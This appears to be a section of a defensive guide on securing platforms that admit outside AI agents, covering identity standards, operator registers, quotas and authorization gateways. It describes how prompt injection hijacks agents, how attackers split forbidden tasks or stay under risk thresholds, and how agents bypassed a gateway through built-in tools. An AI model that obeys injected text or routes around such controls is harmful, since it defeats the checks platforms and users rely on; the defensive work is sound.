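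Certification can also wait, but for a different reason. A certificate would show that an agent passed an outside body's tests, but the operator can replace the model or its instructions the next day. Hostile text can also redirect an agent that passed honestly. The supporting technology is also young. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the leaders of a community project on agent security, calls identity, naming and trust models for agents "emerging but immature".

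The joint guidance goes further than certificates and recommends that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. This would catch a swapped program but not an unmodified agent that obeys a malicious comment, and few independent researchers could supply such a proof from a laptop. A platform might reasonably demand certification later for payments, where a third party bears the loss.

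Filters that look for prompt injections or leaked secrets are easy to add and worth switching on early. Filtering for secrets would have helped Moltbook even if its database had been perfectly secure, because agents published secrets themselves. *Agents in the Wild* counted 572 matches for access-key patterns, from 101 agents, and *Form Without Function* (2026) found cloud-service keys and passwords in the site's content. But no other control depends on these filters, and a platform should not delay opening until they work well.

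The drawback of waiting is that, without scores or certificates, a platform has to treat careful operators like strangers and give everybody low quotas at first.

### A checklist to pass before opening

The tests below are ordered so that each control comes after the ones it depends on. The pass marks are suggestions for a small trial and are not taken from any standard, so a platform with faster traffic or more sensitive data should tighten them. Someone who did not build the system should run the tests, using test accounts and invented data.

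| Control | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Database access | Try to read and change every table, first without logging in and then with an ordinary agent's token | Every request for private data and every unauthorised change fails |
| Uploaded files | Upload a file that tries to read a planted fake password, contact an outside address and reach an internal service | All the attempts fail, and the platform destroys the processing environment after the job |
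| Separate accounts | Have two agents of one operator perform the same action | Staff can name the right agent each time, and neither agent's token works for the other's account |
| Revocation | Revoke a token while its agent is working | Every request with it fails within 60 seconds on every server, and the operator's other agent keeps working |
| Permissions | Use a token that allows only comments to attempt every other kind of action | The platform refuses every attempt |
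| Quotas | Exceed the limit with one account, then spread the same requests across several accounts of one operator | The platform refuses the first request over the limit in both cases |
| Logs | Use an agent's token to try to change or delete a log entry | The attempt fails and itself appears in the log |
| Alerts | Send a harmless burst of unusual activity at night | The person on call responds within 15 minutes |
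| Rollback | Vandalise 100 test pages while other accounts edit them too | Staff restore every page within an hour and keep the other accounts' edits |
| Named person on call | Have an outsider report an invented flaw through the public security address at a weekend | A named person replies within 30 minutes and can stop all agent writing without asking anyone |

The time limit for revoking an agent's access is based on the pace of real attacks. The Hugging Face attackers averaged one action every 22 seconds. At that pace, a ten-minute delay would allow about 27 further actions, and a one-minute delay about three. For the same reason, the person on call should not need anyone else's approval to stop writes to the platform.

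The rollback test includes other accounts' edits because restoring a saved copy is easy when there are no other edits to keep. Pirch and colleagues saved a clean copy of each virtual machine and returned to it before every attack, so that no test affected the next. A platform can do this with its test site, but on a live site it would erase whatever honest users had written since the copy was saved.

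If a control fails, staff should repair it, then repeat its test and all the tests below it. They should also repeat the database test whenever developers add a table, since the new table may have no rules.

Many volunteer platforms can't keep someone on duty around the clock. They can turn off agents' write access whenever nobody is on duty, which makes the site less useful to agents but costs almost nothing.

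### Learning by opening

Wiz concludes from Moltbook that security is an iterative process and that repeated rounds of repair are common on new platforms. This forgiving view has some merit. Each fix at Moltbook led the researchers to another gap, and a public site attracts expert attention that its owner could not have afforded. The joint guidance also says that existing evaluation methods only partly capture real conditions. Meta still bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026, so the exposure did not ruin the business.

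Moltbook's security gaps could have been found without a large number of users. A database without access rules is just as open with ten test accounts as with 1.5 million, so an outside tester could have sent the same queries the week before launch. The tester would have read only invented messages and taken over only dummy agents. Instead, the gaps exposed real people's email addresses and keys, and those people suffered most of the harm.

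A closed trial misses some problems. Testers who know how a system should work tend to use it that way, and a few invited operators will not show what spammers would try or how moderators cope with strangers. It therefore makes sense to look for faults in the platform's own systems in a closed trial and to study how agents behave in a small public one. An outside tester costs money, and the extra weeks may let a competitor open first. A small platform could avoid the fee by trading tests with another platform.

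### How current guidance orders the same controls

The best-known list of agent risks is the top ten for agentic applications, which OWASP, a community project on software security, released on 9 December 2025. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), illustrates most of the risks with real incidents. The first risk is goal hijack, in which hidden text gives an agent a new aim, followed by tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privileges. Unexpected code execution is fifth and rogue agents are tenth.

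The OWASP Agentic Top 10 classifies dangers but does not give an order for building controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* describes it as a shared vocabulary for comparing planned uses with known risks, and it works well for that. A platform team that used it as a building plan would begin with defences against prompt injection, which are a poor foundation while models cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

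The list also addresses people who build or run agents, and a platform does neither for the agents it admits. The platform cannot see the memory in which memory poisoning, the sixth risk, takes place. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* explains OWASP's principle of "least agency" as giving an agent only the autonomy its task requires. A platform can restrict what an outside agent's token permits, but not how much the agent decides for itself. Moltbook's central fault was a database without access rules, an ordinary web-security failure that could have happened on a site with no agents.

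The two approaches mostly agree on substance. The table of main mitigations in Sotiropoulos's slides includes sandboxes, narrow permissions, rate limits and logs that record where each action came from. It covers prevention and detection but not restoring damaged content. A company that runs agents on its own files may already have backups for other reasons, but an open platform that publishes strangers' edits needs to know that it can undo them.

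The joint guidance comes closest to the order proposed here. Its appendix lists sandboxed infrastructure, rate limits, least privilege, expiring credentials and regular tests of the incident response plan as prerequisites for introducing agents. The list starts with strong authentication but is not ranked. Order matters less for an organisation that chooses its own agents than for a platform that strangers can probe. Elsewhere, the guidance uses "rollback" to mean returning an agent system to known good behaviour, which is a separate job from restoring other people's posts and needs different tools.

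The clearest disagreement is with the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a technical standard for Australian government bodies. It follows a system from design to retirement and places kill switches and rollback in the final stage, decommissioning. This may be only a matter of arrangement, since the addendum describes these tools as ways to halt agents rapidly and contain harm. But a team that works through the document in order could launch an agent before it has either tool, and an agent can do harm on its first day.

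OWASP's newer framework gives platforms that are not ready for agents two options. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that the framework compares the kind of agent an organisation uses with the maturity of its oversight. Where oversight falls short, the organisation can either build controls designed for agents or cut the agents' permissions until its existing controls are enough. For an open platform without a tested rollback system, cutting permissions means giving agents read-only access while staff build one.

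## Establishing who answers for each agent

Separate accounts let staff tell two agents apart and stop one of them, but an account name doesn't show who runs the agent. Suppose a company runs an agent that comments on a preprint server for a biologist, and the agent falsely accuses another scientist of fraud. The moderators need to know which software sent the comment, whether the biologist authorised it and who will answer the complaint. A platform can know one of these things without knowing the others.

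Existing tools can identify the software and record the user's authority fairly well, but no technical standard yet establishes who is responsible for an agent. The platform has to establish that itself by registering an operator before an agent may run code, spend money or access private data. It can require less from agents that only read or comment.

### Which software is calling

Automated visitors have traditionally identified themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text that anyone can copy. A network address is not much better, because many agents run on rented machines and the address may reveal only the cloud company. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that agents sign their requests instead. Their scheme, known as Web Bot Auth, uses a private key to make signatures and a matching public key that lets anyone check them. It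 works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent signs the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature starts and stops being valid.
3. The agent sends the signature and the key's address along with the request.
4. The platform fetches the key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.

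If the check succeeds, the platform knows that whoever controls the web address vouches for the key that signed the request. Staff can then recognise the address in later requests, count its requests or block it. But as Meunier and Major point out, a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. The scheme therefore helps platforms recognise honest agents that want to be recognised, but does little to catch other agents.

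A platform that accepts posts should ask for more than the minimum signature, which covers the site's name but not the page or the content. Someone who captured a signed request to read a page could reuse its signature to post a comment on the same site until the signature expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, which gives an attacker plenty of time. The platform can require agents to also sign the request type, the page and a fingerprint of the content, and can refuse signatures more than a few minutes old.

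The draft also has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its page, but platforms will accept it until their saved copies expire, which takes a day in the draft's example. A platform that wants to stop an agent within a minute has to block the address in its own systems.

An unsigned request may come from a person, an old crawler or an agent whose operator has never heard of the scheme, so staff should not infer anything about the sender from a missing signature.

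### On whose authority the agent acts

OAuth is a widely used system that lets one service use a person's account on another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who allows an online calendar to read her itinerary from an airline.

An agent can get access in the same way. The company in the example first registers its agent with the preprint server. When the biologist wants to use the agent, the server asks her to log in on its own page and shows her the agent's name and the permissions it requests. If she agrees, the server sends the company a short-lived code, which the company exchanges for an access token. The agent presents this token with each request. The company never sees her password, and she can cancel the agent's access without changing her password.

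An ordinary OAuth token may name only the user's account, so the server's log would attribute the agent's comment to the biologist alone. Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, can correct this. The company sends the server one token for the biologist and another for the agent. The server checks both and issues a new token that names her as the subject and the agent as the actor. The log then shows that the agent posted on her behalf, and staff can suspend the agent for all its users without closing her account.

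The new token is good evidence that somebody logged in as the biologist and approved certain permissions. It does not show that she read them carefully, or that she wanted this particular comment. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get frequent approval requests start granting them without proper review.

The evidence gets weaker when agents pass work to other agents. The biologist's agent might hire a statistics agent from a second company, which then sends a file to a third. Each handover should narrow the permissions so that no later agent can do more than she allowed. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, concludes that OAuth handles a single handover well but that no deployed standard lets a platform verify a longer chain. Until one does, a platform can require that only registered agents contact it and that each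 registered operator also answer for its subcontractors.

### Who answers for the result

South and colleagues propose a delegation credential that ties the agent to an identified person. Any platform that trusts the person's identity provider can check it. The credential combines three tokens:

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token with information about her.
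2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which can describe its abilities and limits as well as name it. A company that supplies agents could do this step automatically.
3. She signs a delegation token that contains fingerprints of the other two, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether she has withdrawn it.
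4. The agent presents the credential to the platform, which checks the signatures, the expiry date and the permissions before it allows the action.

The user's signature makes it harder for her to deny later that she authorised the agent. But the credential is only as reliable as the login behind it. South and colleagues allow the user's identity to be anything from an email account to a much stronger digital identity, so someone with a hundred free email addresses could sign a hundred valid delegations.

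The credential also names the user, who may not be the operator. In the example, the biologist chose the task, but the company chose the model and wrote its instructions. Courts may well hold companies responsible for such choices. South and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost because the chatbot was part of its own service. They are also uncertain how the law of agency, under which people answer for representatives they appoint, will apply to autonomous software.

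A platform can avoid much of this uncertainty by assigning responsibility in its terms. The operator answers for how the agent behaves, and the user answers for the tasks she gives it. If she runs an open-source agent on her own laptop, she is also the operator and answers for both. The platform should record each operator's name, the agents it runs and a contact address. Before activating an operator's first agent, the platform should message that address and wait for a reply. Hugging Face spent most of a week not knowing which operator to contact about the attack on its servers. With a register, staff would know whom to contact when a registered agent misbehaves, though it would not have identified those intruders, who never signed up.

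A stranger can control an agent even when it passes all of these checks. Suppose the biologist's agent reads a comment containing a prompt injection that tells it to post a link in every discussion. The agent's next request carries a valid signature, a current token and a genuine delegation, and the agent is allowed to post. Otsuka and colleagues explain that an attacker can inject instructions or steal credentials without changing the underlying model, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Identity checks help staff decide whom to call and which agents to stop, but usually only after the first bad post has appeared.

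Payment systems can do better by tying each approval to one transaction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as *Provable Authority* (2026) describes it, turns a user's approval into a signed mandate bound to the transaction's contents, so a hijacked agent could not use an approval for a textbook to buy a gift card. *Provable Authority* also proposes checking the agent's authority against the organisation's current records before issuing a single-use credential. Approving each transaction is worth the trouble for purchases, but few people would approve 50 comments a day one at a time, or read them properly if they did.

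### Where the standards stand in late 2026

OAuth is mature, and a platform can use it now. Web Bot Auth is still a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The version of 1 September 2026 expires on 5 March 2027 and does not cover delegation.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), was published on 5 February and asked for comments by 2 April on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Its subjects include auditing, delegation and defences against prompt injection, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization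 standards*. The paper does not specify what a platform should build. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, which have shaped its plans for a demonstration project, according to the Identiverse conference session description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

Otsuka and colleagues think the gaps in agent identity are structural and that engineering alone won't close them. That may be true for a bank whose agents hire other agents across several countries. A preprint server has an easier problem because it issues the accounts and can refuse any agent whose operator it doesn't know. It can use OAuth for permissions, accept signed requests from operators that offer them, and keep its own register of who is responsible for each agent.

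The server should also issue each agent its own credential, rather than assume that the operator has already given it one. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% use shared keys for them.

### False identities in numbers

Moltbook had 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. If Moltbook had limited each owner to five agents, those owners could have registered at most 85,000, about 6% of the actual number.

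The cap would have worked only if owners could not easily create more accounts. To get back to 1.5 million agents, they would have needed 300,000 accounts. That would be very difficult if each account required a passport check, but much easier if each required only an email address. A per-owner cap can therefore be only as effective as the platform's check that each account belongs to a different owner.

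Some platforms, including EinsteinArena, require each new account to solve a proof-of-work puzzle rather than pass an identity check. The newcomer's computer must find a number whose hash, the output of a scrambling function, starts with a certain number of zeros. The computer has no shortcut and must try one number after another, but the platform can check the answer by computing a single hash.

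The cost is easy to calculate. Each binary digit, or bit, of a hash has an even chance of being zero. A puzzle that requires 24 leading zero bits therefore takes 2^24 attempts on average, or about 16.8 million. At an assumed speed of 10 million hashes a second:

- one account takes about 1.7 seconds
- a million accounts take about 19 days on one processor core
- a million accounts take under 5 hours on 100 cores

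If a core costs 5 cents an hour to rent, the million accounts cost about $23. The puzzle slows mass account creation, which may give staff time to notice it, but does not cap the number of accounts.

The platform could make the puzzle harder, but no setting would be quick for all honest users and still expensive for every attacker. Each extra zero bit doubles the work. With 35 bits, one account would take nearly an hour on a single core, and a million accounts would cost about $48,000 at the same price. An honest student with an old laptop would have to wait that hour, while an attacker with graphics cards could run the same search hundreds of times faster.

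Moltbook used a different kind of test, intended to confirm that a poster was an AI. Such a test has to rely on something a language model can do more easily than a person, and passing it shows at most that an AI took part. A person could have a chatbot complete the test and then post their own text, and one operator could use a single model to pass it for ten thousand accounts. Even a perfect test would not have identified the person to contact when an agent posted a scam.

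### Four ways to limit identities

A platform that wants a reliable cap has to tie each operator to something hard to duplicate. The main candidates are a person, an organisation, a sum of money and another member's reputation.

| Check | Cost | Privacy | Who may lose out | How attackers get around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a unique human | Each person must enrol with a trusted issuer | Good if the issuer withholds the name | People without accepted documents, or who refuse a face scan | Renting other people's credentials |
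| Verified organisation | Staff time for each application | Little loss for institutions, more for one-person firms | Independent researchers and informal groups | Registering shell companies |
| Refundable deposit | Money tied up, but little staff time | Payments usually reveal the payer | People with little money or no bank account | Paying, if the gain is larger |
| Vouching by members | Members' time | Reveals who knows whom | Newcomers without contacts | Finding friends or paid members who vouch for anyone |

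Proof of a unique human does the most to limit the number of agents, but it may leave staff with nobody to contact. A well-designed credential shows that an applicant is a person who has not registered before, without revealing who the person is. Staff can ban that person permanently, but the platform still needs a working contact address so that staff can ask why an agent is posting nonsense.

Verifying organisations helps staff find someone responsible, because a university or company usually has a public address, a legal identity and a reputation to lose. It does less to limit the number of agents where registering a company is cheap. An honest researcher without an employer may also find verification harder to pass than a spammer with a shell company.

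A deposit makes creating many false identities far more expensive than a puzzle does. At $20 per operator, a million false identities would tie up $20 million. But an attacker loses only the deposits on accounts the platform catches. If staff catch one in ten, each account costs the attacker an average of $2. A $20 deposit may also be trivial to a company but several days' income to a student in a poor country. The platform also needs a fair procedure for deciding when to keep the money.

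Vouching suits communities whose members know each other's work, and some preprint servers already ask new authors for an endorsement. It works best when members face a penalty for vouching badly. For example, a member who vouches for a spammer could lose the right to vouch for a year. But vouching favours people who are already well connected, and an established group could use it to keep critics out.

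A platform can exclude fewer people by accepting any of the four checks, but attackers will then choose whichever is easiest for them. The platform could therefore give operators who use a weaker check a lower quota, such as one agent rather than five. A research repository should probably start with verified organisations and vouching, because both give staff somebody to contact, and let people who can use neither pay a deposit instead.

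### When an operator may stay anonymous

Some operators have good reasons to stay anonymous. A doctoral student's agent may find errors in papers by the student's supervisor, and a government scientist may risk their job by publishing an inconvenient result. A register of operators could also leak. Moltbook exposed 35,000 email addresses, and a leaked list linking critics' real names to their agents could do much more harm.

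Identity systems can also enable tracking. South and colleagues warn that a provider that handles every login can follow an agent across services. Meunier and Major prefer keys that represent a company or a role, because sites could use a key tied to one person to track that person.

A platform can reasonably allow anonymous agents where it can limit the harm they do, or judge their contributions, without knowing who runs them. They can read public pages, since staff can slow down or block an agent that reads too much. They can also post labelled comments if a moderator checks them before publication. Accusations against a named person are an exception, because the accused needs somebody to answer for them.

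Papers are harder to check because staff can rerun the code but can't easily detect invented data. A platform could let an author publish under a pseudonym if a trusted third party, such as a university library, knows the author's identity and will pass on messages. This would hide the author's identity from readers and colleagues, but a court could still order the third party to reveal it.

Anonymous operators are not acceptable for agents that run code, spend money, read private files or delete records. A single one of these actions can harm someone, who then deserves compensation or at least an explanation. Banning an anonymous operator is also a weak penalty, because the operator can come back under another name.

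A platform can't enforce a cap per operator if it doesn't know who the operators are. It can instead give all anonymous agents one shared daily limit. With a limit of 200 comments, an attacker with a million accounts still gets no more than 200, and one moderator spending 30 seconds on each can check them all in under two hours. The attacker could use up the whole limit, so honest contributors who rely on this route may have to wait.

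### Agents that use a person's login

These checks all miss an agent that uses a person's ordinary login without identifying itself as an agent. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity shows how hard it is to keep such agents out and how the law may assign responsibility for them.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the assistant. She found strong evidence that it entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon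 wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

A federal appeals court lifted that order on 4 August, for reasons that depend on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant is a tool and that the user accesses Amazon. Ropes & Gray note that the outcome could differ for an agent whose own servers contact the platform directly.

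The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Eslinger reported on 1 December that a judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

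The August ruling decides who accessed Amazon's computers under the anti-hacking laws, but it doesn't decide who must pay if the assistant buys the wrong thing. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort claims. The court also said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on the article, asks where that leaves users, who could face claims from Amazon for using a product that Perplexity built and promoted.

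Contract claims can succeed where anti-hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray notes that LinkedIn could not use the same federal law to stop hiQ from copying public profiles. LinkedIn later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken its user agreement. A platform's terms should therefore state whether users may let agents use their logins, and that account holders are responsible for what those agents do.

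Enforcing the rule strictly against every user would be unfair, because some won't know that their assistant hides what it is. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta maintains that Muse cannot see passwords. An ordinary shopper cannot tell which company is right. If a first offence did no serious harm, staff could explain the rule and direct the user to the registered route.

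Undeclared agents can also hurt the people they serve. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal as a doctor. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a specialist's video that the agent cannot process. The agent writes a diagnosis anyway, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the agent had declared itself and its limits, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

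Platforms cannot reliably detect these agents, so they should protect dangerous actions in every account. Before a purchase or a permanent deletion, a platform can ask for something that software in a browser cannot supply alone, such as a touch on a physical security key. A careless user may touch the key without reading the request, but the platform still has evidence that a person was there.

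## Limiting what an admitted agent can do

A register of operators gives staff someone to contact after an agent has caused harm. To limit that harm, the platform has to check every request before acting on it, using software the agent cannot change. Fixed permissions block the most dangerous actions, but an agent can still do damage by repeating permitted actions, combining them or dividing them among other agents. Platforms therefore also need to set quotas for each operator and require human approval for some kinds of action. They should require approval sparingly, because it works only while reviewers can keep up.

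### Five ways to decide a request

The simplest design gives each account a fixed role, such as reader, commenter or curator. When a request arrives, the server looks up the account's role and checks whether the action is on that role's list of permitted actions. Staff can easily read and audit these lists. But a curator who may replace one dataset can usually replace five hundred, because the role's permissions don't depend on the task.

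A narrowly scoped token limits an agent's permission to a specific task. For example, it might let an agent replace dataset 12 within the next ten minutes and do nothing else. With some tokens, an agent that delegates part of a job can add restrictions but not remove them. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that the choice of scope may itself depend on a language model. If the model chooses too wide a scope, the token will permit more than the task requires.

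Expiry times alone are a weak limit on fast agents. A thief who sends five requests a second can use a ten-minute token 3,000 times. If the token also expires after 20 uses, the thief can make at most 20 requests. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an analysis in which limiting tokens by number of uses instead of time cut unauthorised operations 120-fold.

A gateway is a checkpoint between the agent and whatever it tries to change. It can examine the type of action and the details of a request, such as a file's size or a message's recipient. It works only if the agent cannot bypass it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway with two agent programs and found that when their built-in file and web tools stayed switched on, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. An open platform can more easily prevent this because it controls its own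 servers and can block every other route. Staff should look for old programming interfaces that still accept changes without going through the gateway.

History-based rules also consider what an account has done before. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) computes a risk score for each request and raises it when the agent has been repeating the same action. The system allows requests with low scores, sends those with higher scores to a person, and refuses those with the highest scores.

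Information-flow control tracks data after an agent has read it. The system labels data as private or untrusted, copies the label to anything computed from that data, and checks the label before anything leaves the system. This requires control over the program that runs the agent. A platform cannot observe how a third-party agent processes data, so it cannot tell whether a public comment contains part of a private record that the agent read earlier.

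The practical substitute is to let one party read sensitive data or publish, but not both. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives this rule as an example. A platform should apply it to each operator rather than each agent, because two agents with the same operator can pass data to each other.

### One request through a gateway

Suppose a researcher finds a mistake in dataset 12, which she published on a repository, and tells an agent to replace it with a corrected file. Adapted to a repository, Kodathala's design would handle the request as follows:

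1. The researcher's software signs her instruction with a secret key. The signature covers her identity, the session, a fingerprint of the message, the time and a random number. The gateway refuses any message that is more than 300 seconds old or reuses a random number, so nobody can record the instruction and send it again.
2. The agent asks to replace dataset 12. It presents its token, which names both the researcher and the agent, and quotes the number of her latest verified instruction. The gateway takes her identity from that instruction and ignores anything the agent writes about who approved what.
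3. The gateway checks whether her role permits replacing datasets. If the action is not on the list, it refuses.
4. It checks the details: whether dataset 12 belongs to her, and whether the new file is within the size limit.
5. It checks the quota. Refused requests do not count towards it, so an attacker cannot use up her allowance with requests that were bound to fail.
6. It logs the decision and the reason. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link.
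7. It returns its decision before anything changes. If the answer is yes, the repository stores the corrected file as a new version and keeps the old one.

The repository should also check which version the researcher meant to replace. If a co-author uploads a newer file while her request is waiting, carrying out the request would overwrite the co-author's work. Her request can name the version it is meant to replace, and the repository can refuse the request if that version is no longer current.

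An intruder with full control of the log could rewrite the whole chain. Staff can detect this if they regularly save the latest hash somewhere the intruder cannot reach.

The signed instruction stops a stranger from using the researcher's authority by posting a comment that claims she approved something. But it doesn't help if hidden text causes her agent to upload a corrupted file to dataset 12, because she has permission to replace that dataset. Kodathala acknowledges that only the detailed rules and rate limits constrain this kind of attack. In this example, keeping the old version of the dataset is the best protection.

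Requiring a recent instruction also works less well for agents that run overnight, because they have no recent message to quote. For these agents, the platform has to rely on narrow tokens and low quotas.

### What tests of these systems measured

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios adapted from a study of real agent failures. In each scenario, someone without authority tried to get the agent to do something dangerous. Each model faced each scenario five times and failed it if it attempted the dangerous action even once. Of the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, the best refused every attack and the worst refused three. The most expensive model refused four.

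With the gateway in place, no attempt succeeded. Kodathala says this was predictable because the rules denied those tools to that user. The outcome was the same for every model, which is useful for a platform to know because it cannot choose its visitors' models. The check added at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to respond.

A second test measured how the gateway affected legitimate work. In a simulated bank, the gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. It blocked all seven harmful actions that two models attempted, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%. No attack had succeeded against either model without the gateway, so in this test the gateway reduced useful work without reducing successful attacks. A similar rule on a repository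 would block every new collaborator. Asking a person to approve unfamiliar recipients would be better than refusing them outright.

Fernandez tested history-based rules on 500 financial transfers, each of which was acceptable on its own. A checker with no record of past actions approved all 500. A checker with the same scoring and such a record approved two, began referring requests to a person after three, and refused them after 11. The record made a difference, but such rules can be very strict, and would have stopped nearly all of the transfers even if they had been a company's payroll.

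An earlier version of Fernandez's system also blocked legitimate work. Many harmless actions in one area raised an agent's risk score everywhere, so the system refused unrelated requests. The newer version counts actions separately for each agent, type of action and resource. This solves the problem but lets an attacker do more by spreading requests across several of them. Fernandez also found that an attacker who knows the scoring formula can keep every request just below the threshold, so the system never refuses any of them.

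Each decision took less than a microsecond when the history was in memory. A five-millisecond storage delay cut capacity from 920,000 requests a second to 470, still far more than most repositories need.

Kodathala and Fernandez tested their own systems, mostly on scripted cases. Their results are good evidence that these checks are fast enough, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks a platform would stop once strangers had time to study its rules.

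### What a check on one request misses

An attacker can split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. Tallam cites a study in which this approach succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. In another study Tallam cites, agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to named people through a series of ordinary lookups. A repository hosting the interviews would see only the download, because the searches would happen elsewhere. No rule about later actions can prevent this, so the repository has to decide beforehand whether agents may download the data.

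Restrictions can also be lost when one system passes a permission to another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a token that permits sending any mail. The mail service finds the token valid and would also deliver the summary to Bob. A tester can catch such errors by trying a token meant for one dataset on another.

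Sharing work among agents causes a related problem. In another of the survey's examples, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two others, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, each agent must reserve the item in a shared record before buying it. The system has to check the remaining allowance and reserve it in a single step, or both agents may find it still available.

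Failed connections can lead to duplicates too. If an agent gets no reply to a purchase request, the purchase may still have gone through. Ordinary software resends the request with the same reference number, so the shop can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead change its plan and send a differently worded request under a new number. Revoking the agent's token blocks further attempts but does not show whether the first one worked. The platform should therefore let agents look up the status of a request, and it should keep the allowance reserved until the outcome is known.

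An agent can also gain authority when a permitted action gives it new access. Creating a project on a code host, for example, may produce a key that can upload files. Zhu and Wang propose quarantining any new credential, account or agent until the system has checked what it can do. The check is needed because the same request may return a read-only credential or an administrator's, depending on the provider's settings. A spending limit does not distinguish between the two, and may not apply at all if the resource is free. A refund does not remove the added authority if the agent keeps the credential.

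Zhu and Wang's system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events in their tests and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They wrote these cases themselves, so the tests show that the system follows its rules, but not that the rules cover everything. A platform can adopt the main idea without the whole system. Anything an agent creates should start with no permissions, count towards its operator's limits and stop working when staff revoke that agent.

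### Quotas for agents and for operators

In one of Fernandez's experiments, each agent could take two actions on a shared resource before the system intervened, so a group of 100 agents could take 200. Zhu and Wang describe a party that uses four aliases to enrol four free workers under a rule that permits only one. They propose counting all four against that party.

A platform needs a quota for each agent and a quota for each operator. For example, a repository might allow each agent 50 comments a day and each operator 100. An operator with five agents could then post 100 comments a day instead of 250. The operator's quota makes it pointless to add agents to post more, and the agent's quota prevents one faulty agent from using up the operator's whole allowance.

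Storage, computing time and requests that wait for human approval need their own quotas, because a limit on the number of actions is not enough when some use more resources than others. For example, 50 uploads may fill a disk, while 50 comments take up little space.

If a daily quota of 50 comments resets at midnight, an agent can post 50 just before midnight and 50 just after. Counting comments over the previous 24 hours prevents this. A second limit of five comments a minute would spread 50 comments over at least ten minutes, which gives staff some time to react.

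Operator quotas can be too restrictive for companies that run agents for thousands of people. A limit of 100 comments a day would leave most of their users with none. The platform could raise a company's quota for each user who has authorised its agent, but the company could then invent users to get a higher quota. The platform should count only users who have passed one of the identity checks it applies to operators.

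### How EinsteinArena admits anonymous agents

EinsteinArena shows how much a platform can allow when agents are limited to a few kinds of action. Researchers at Together AI and Stanford opened it on 19 March 2026 for agents to work on unsolved mathematical problems. An agent that solves the proof-of-work puzzle described earlier receives a token, and its operator can stay anonymous.

A registered agent can affect others only by submitting a solution or posting in a discussion. Each solution must consist of data in an exact format, such as the coordinates of a set of spheres. The platform checks the data by running its own program, called a verifier, in a sandbox, so agents never run their own code on the platform. They can download the verifier and test their solutions on their own machines before submitting them.

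The leaderboard shows only each agent's best solution to each problem, and the platform discards submissions that do not improve on it. A solution must beat the leader by a set margin to take first place, so agents cannot get there through rounding differences. An automated filter checks discussion posts before they appear.

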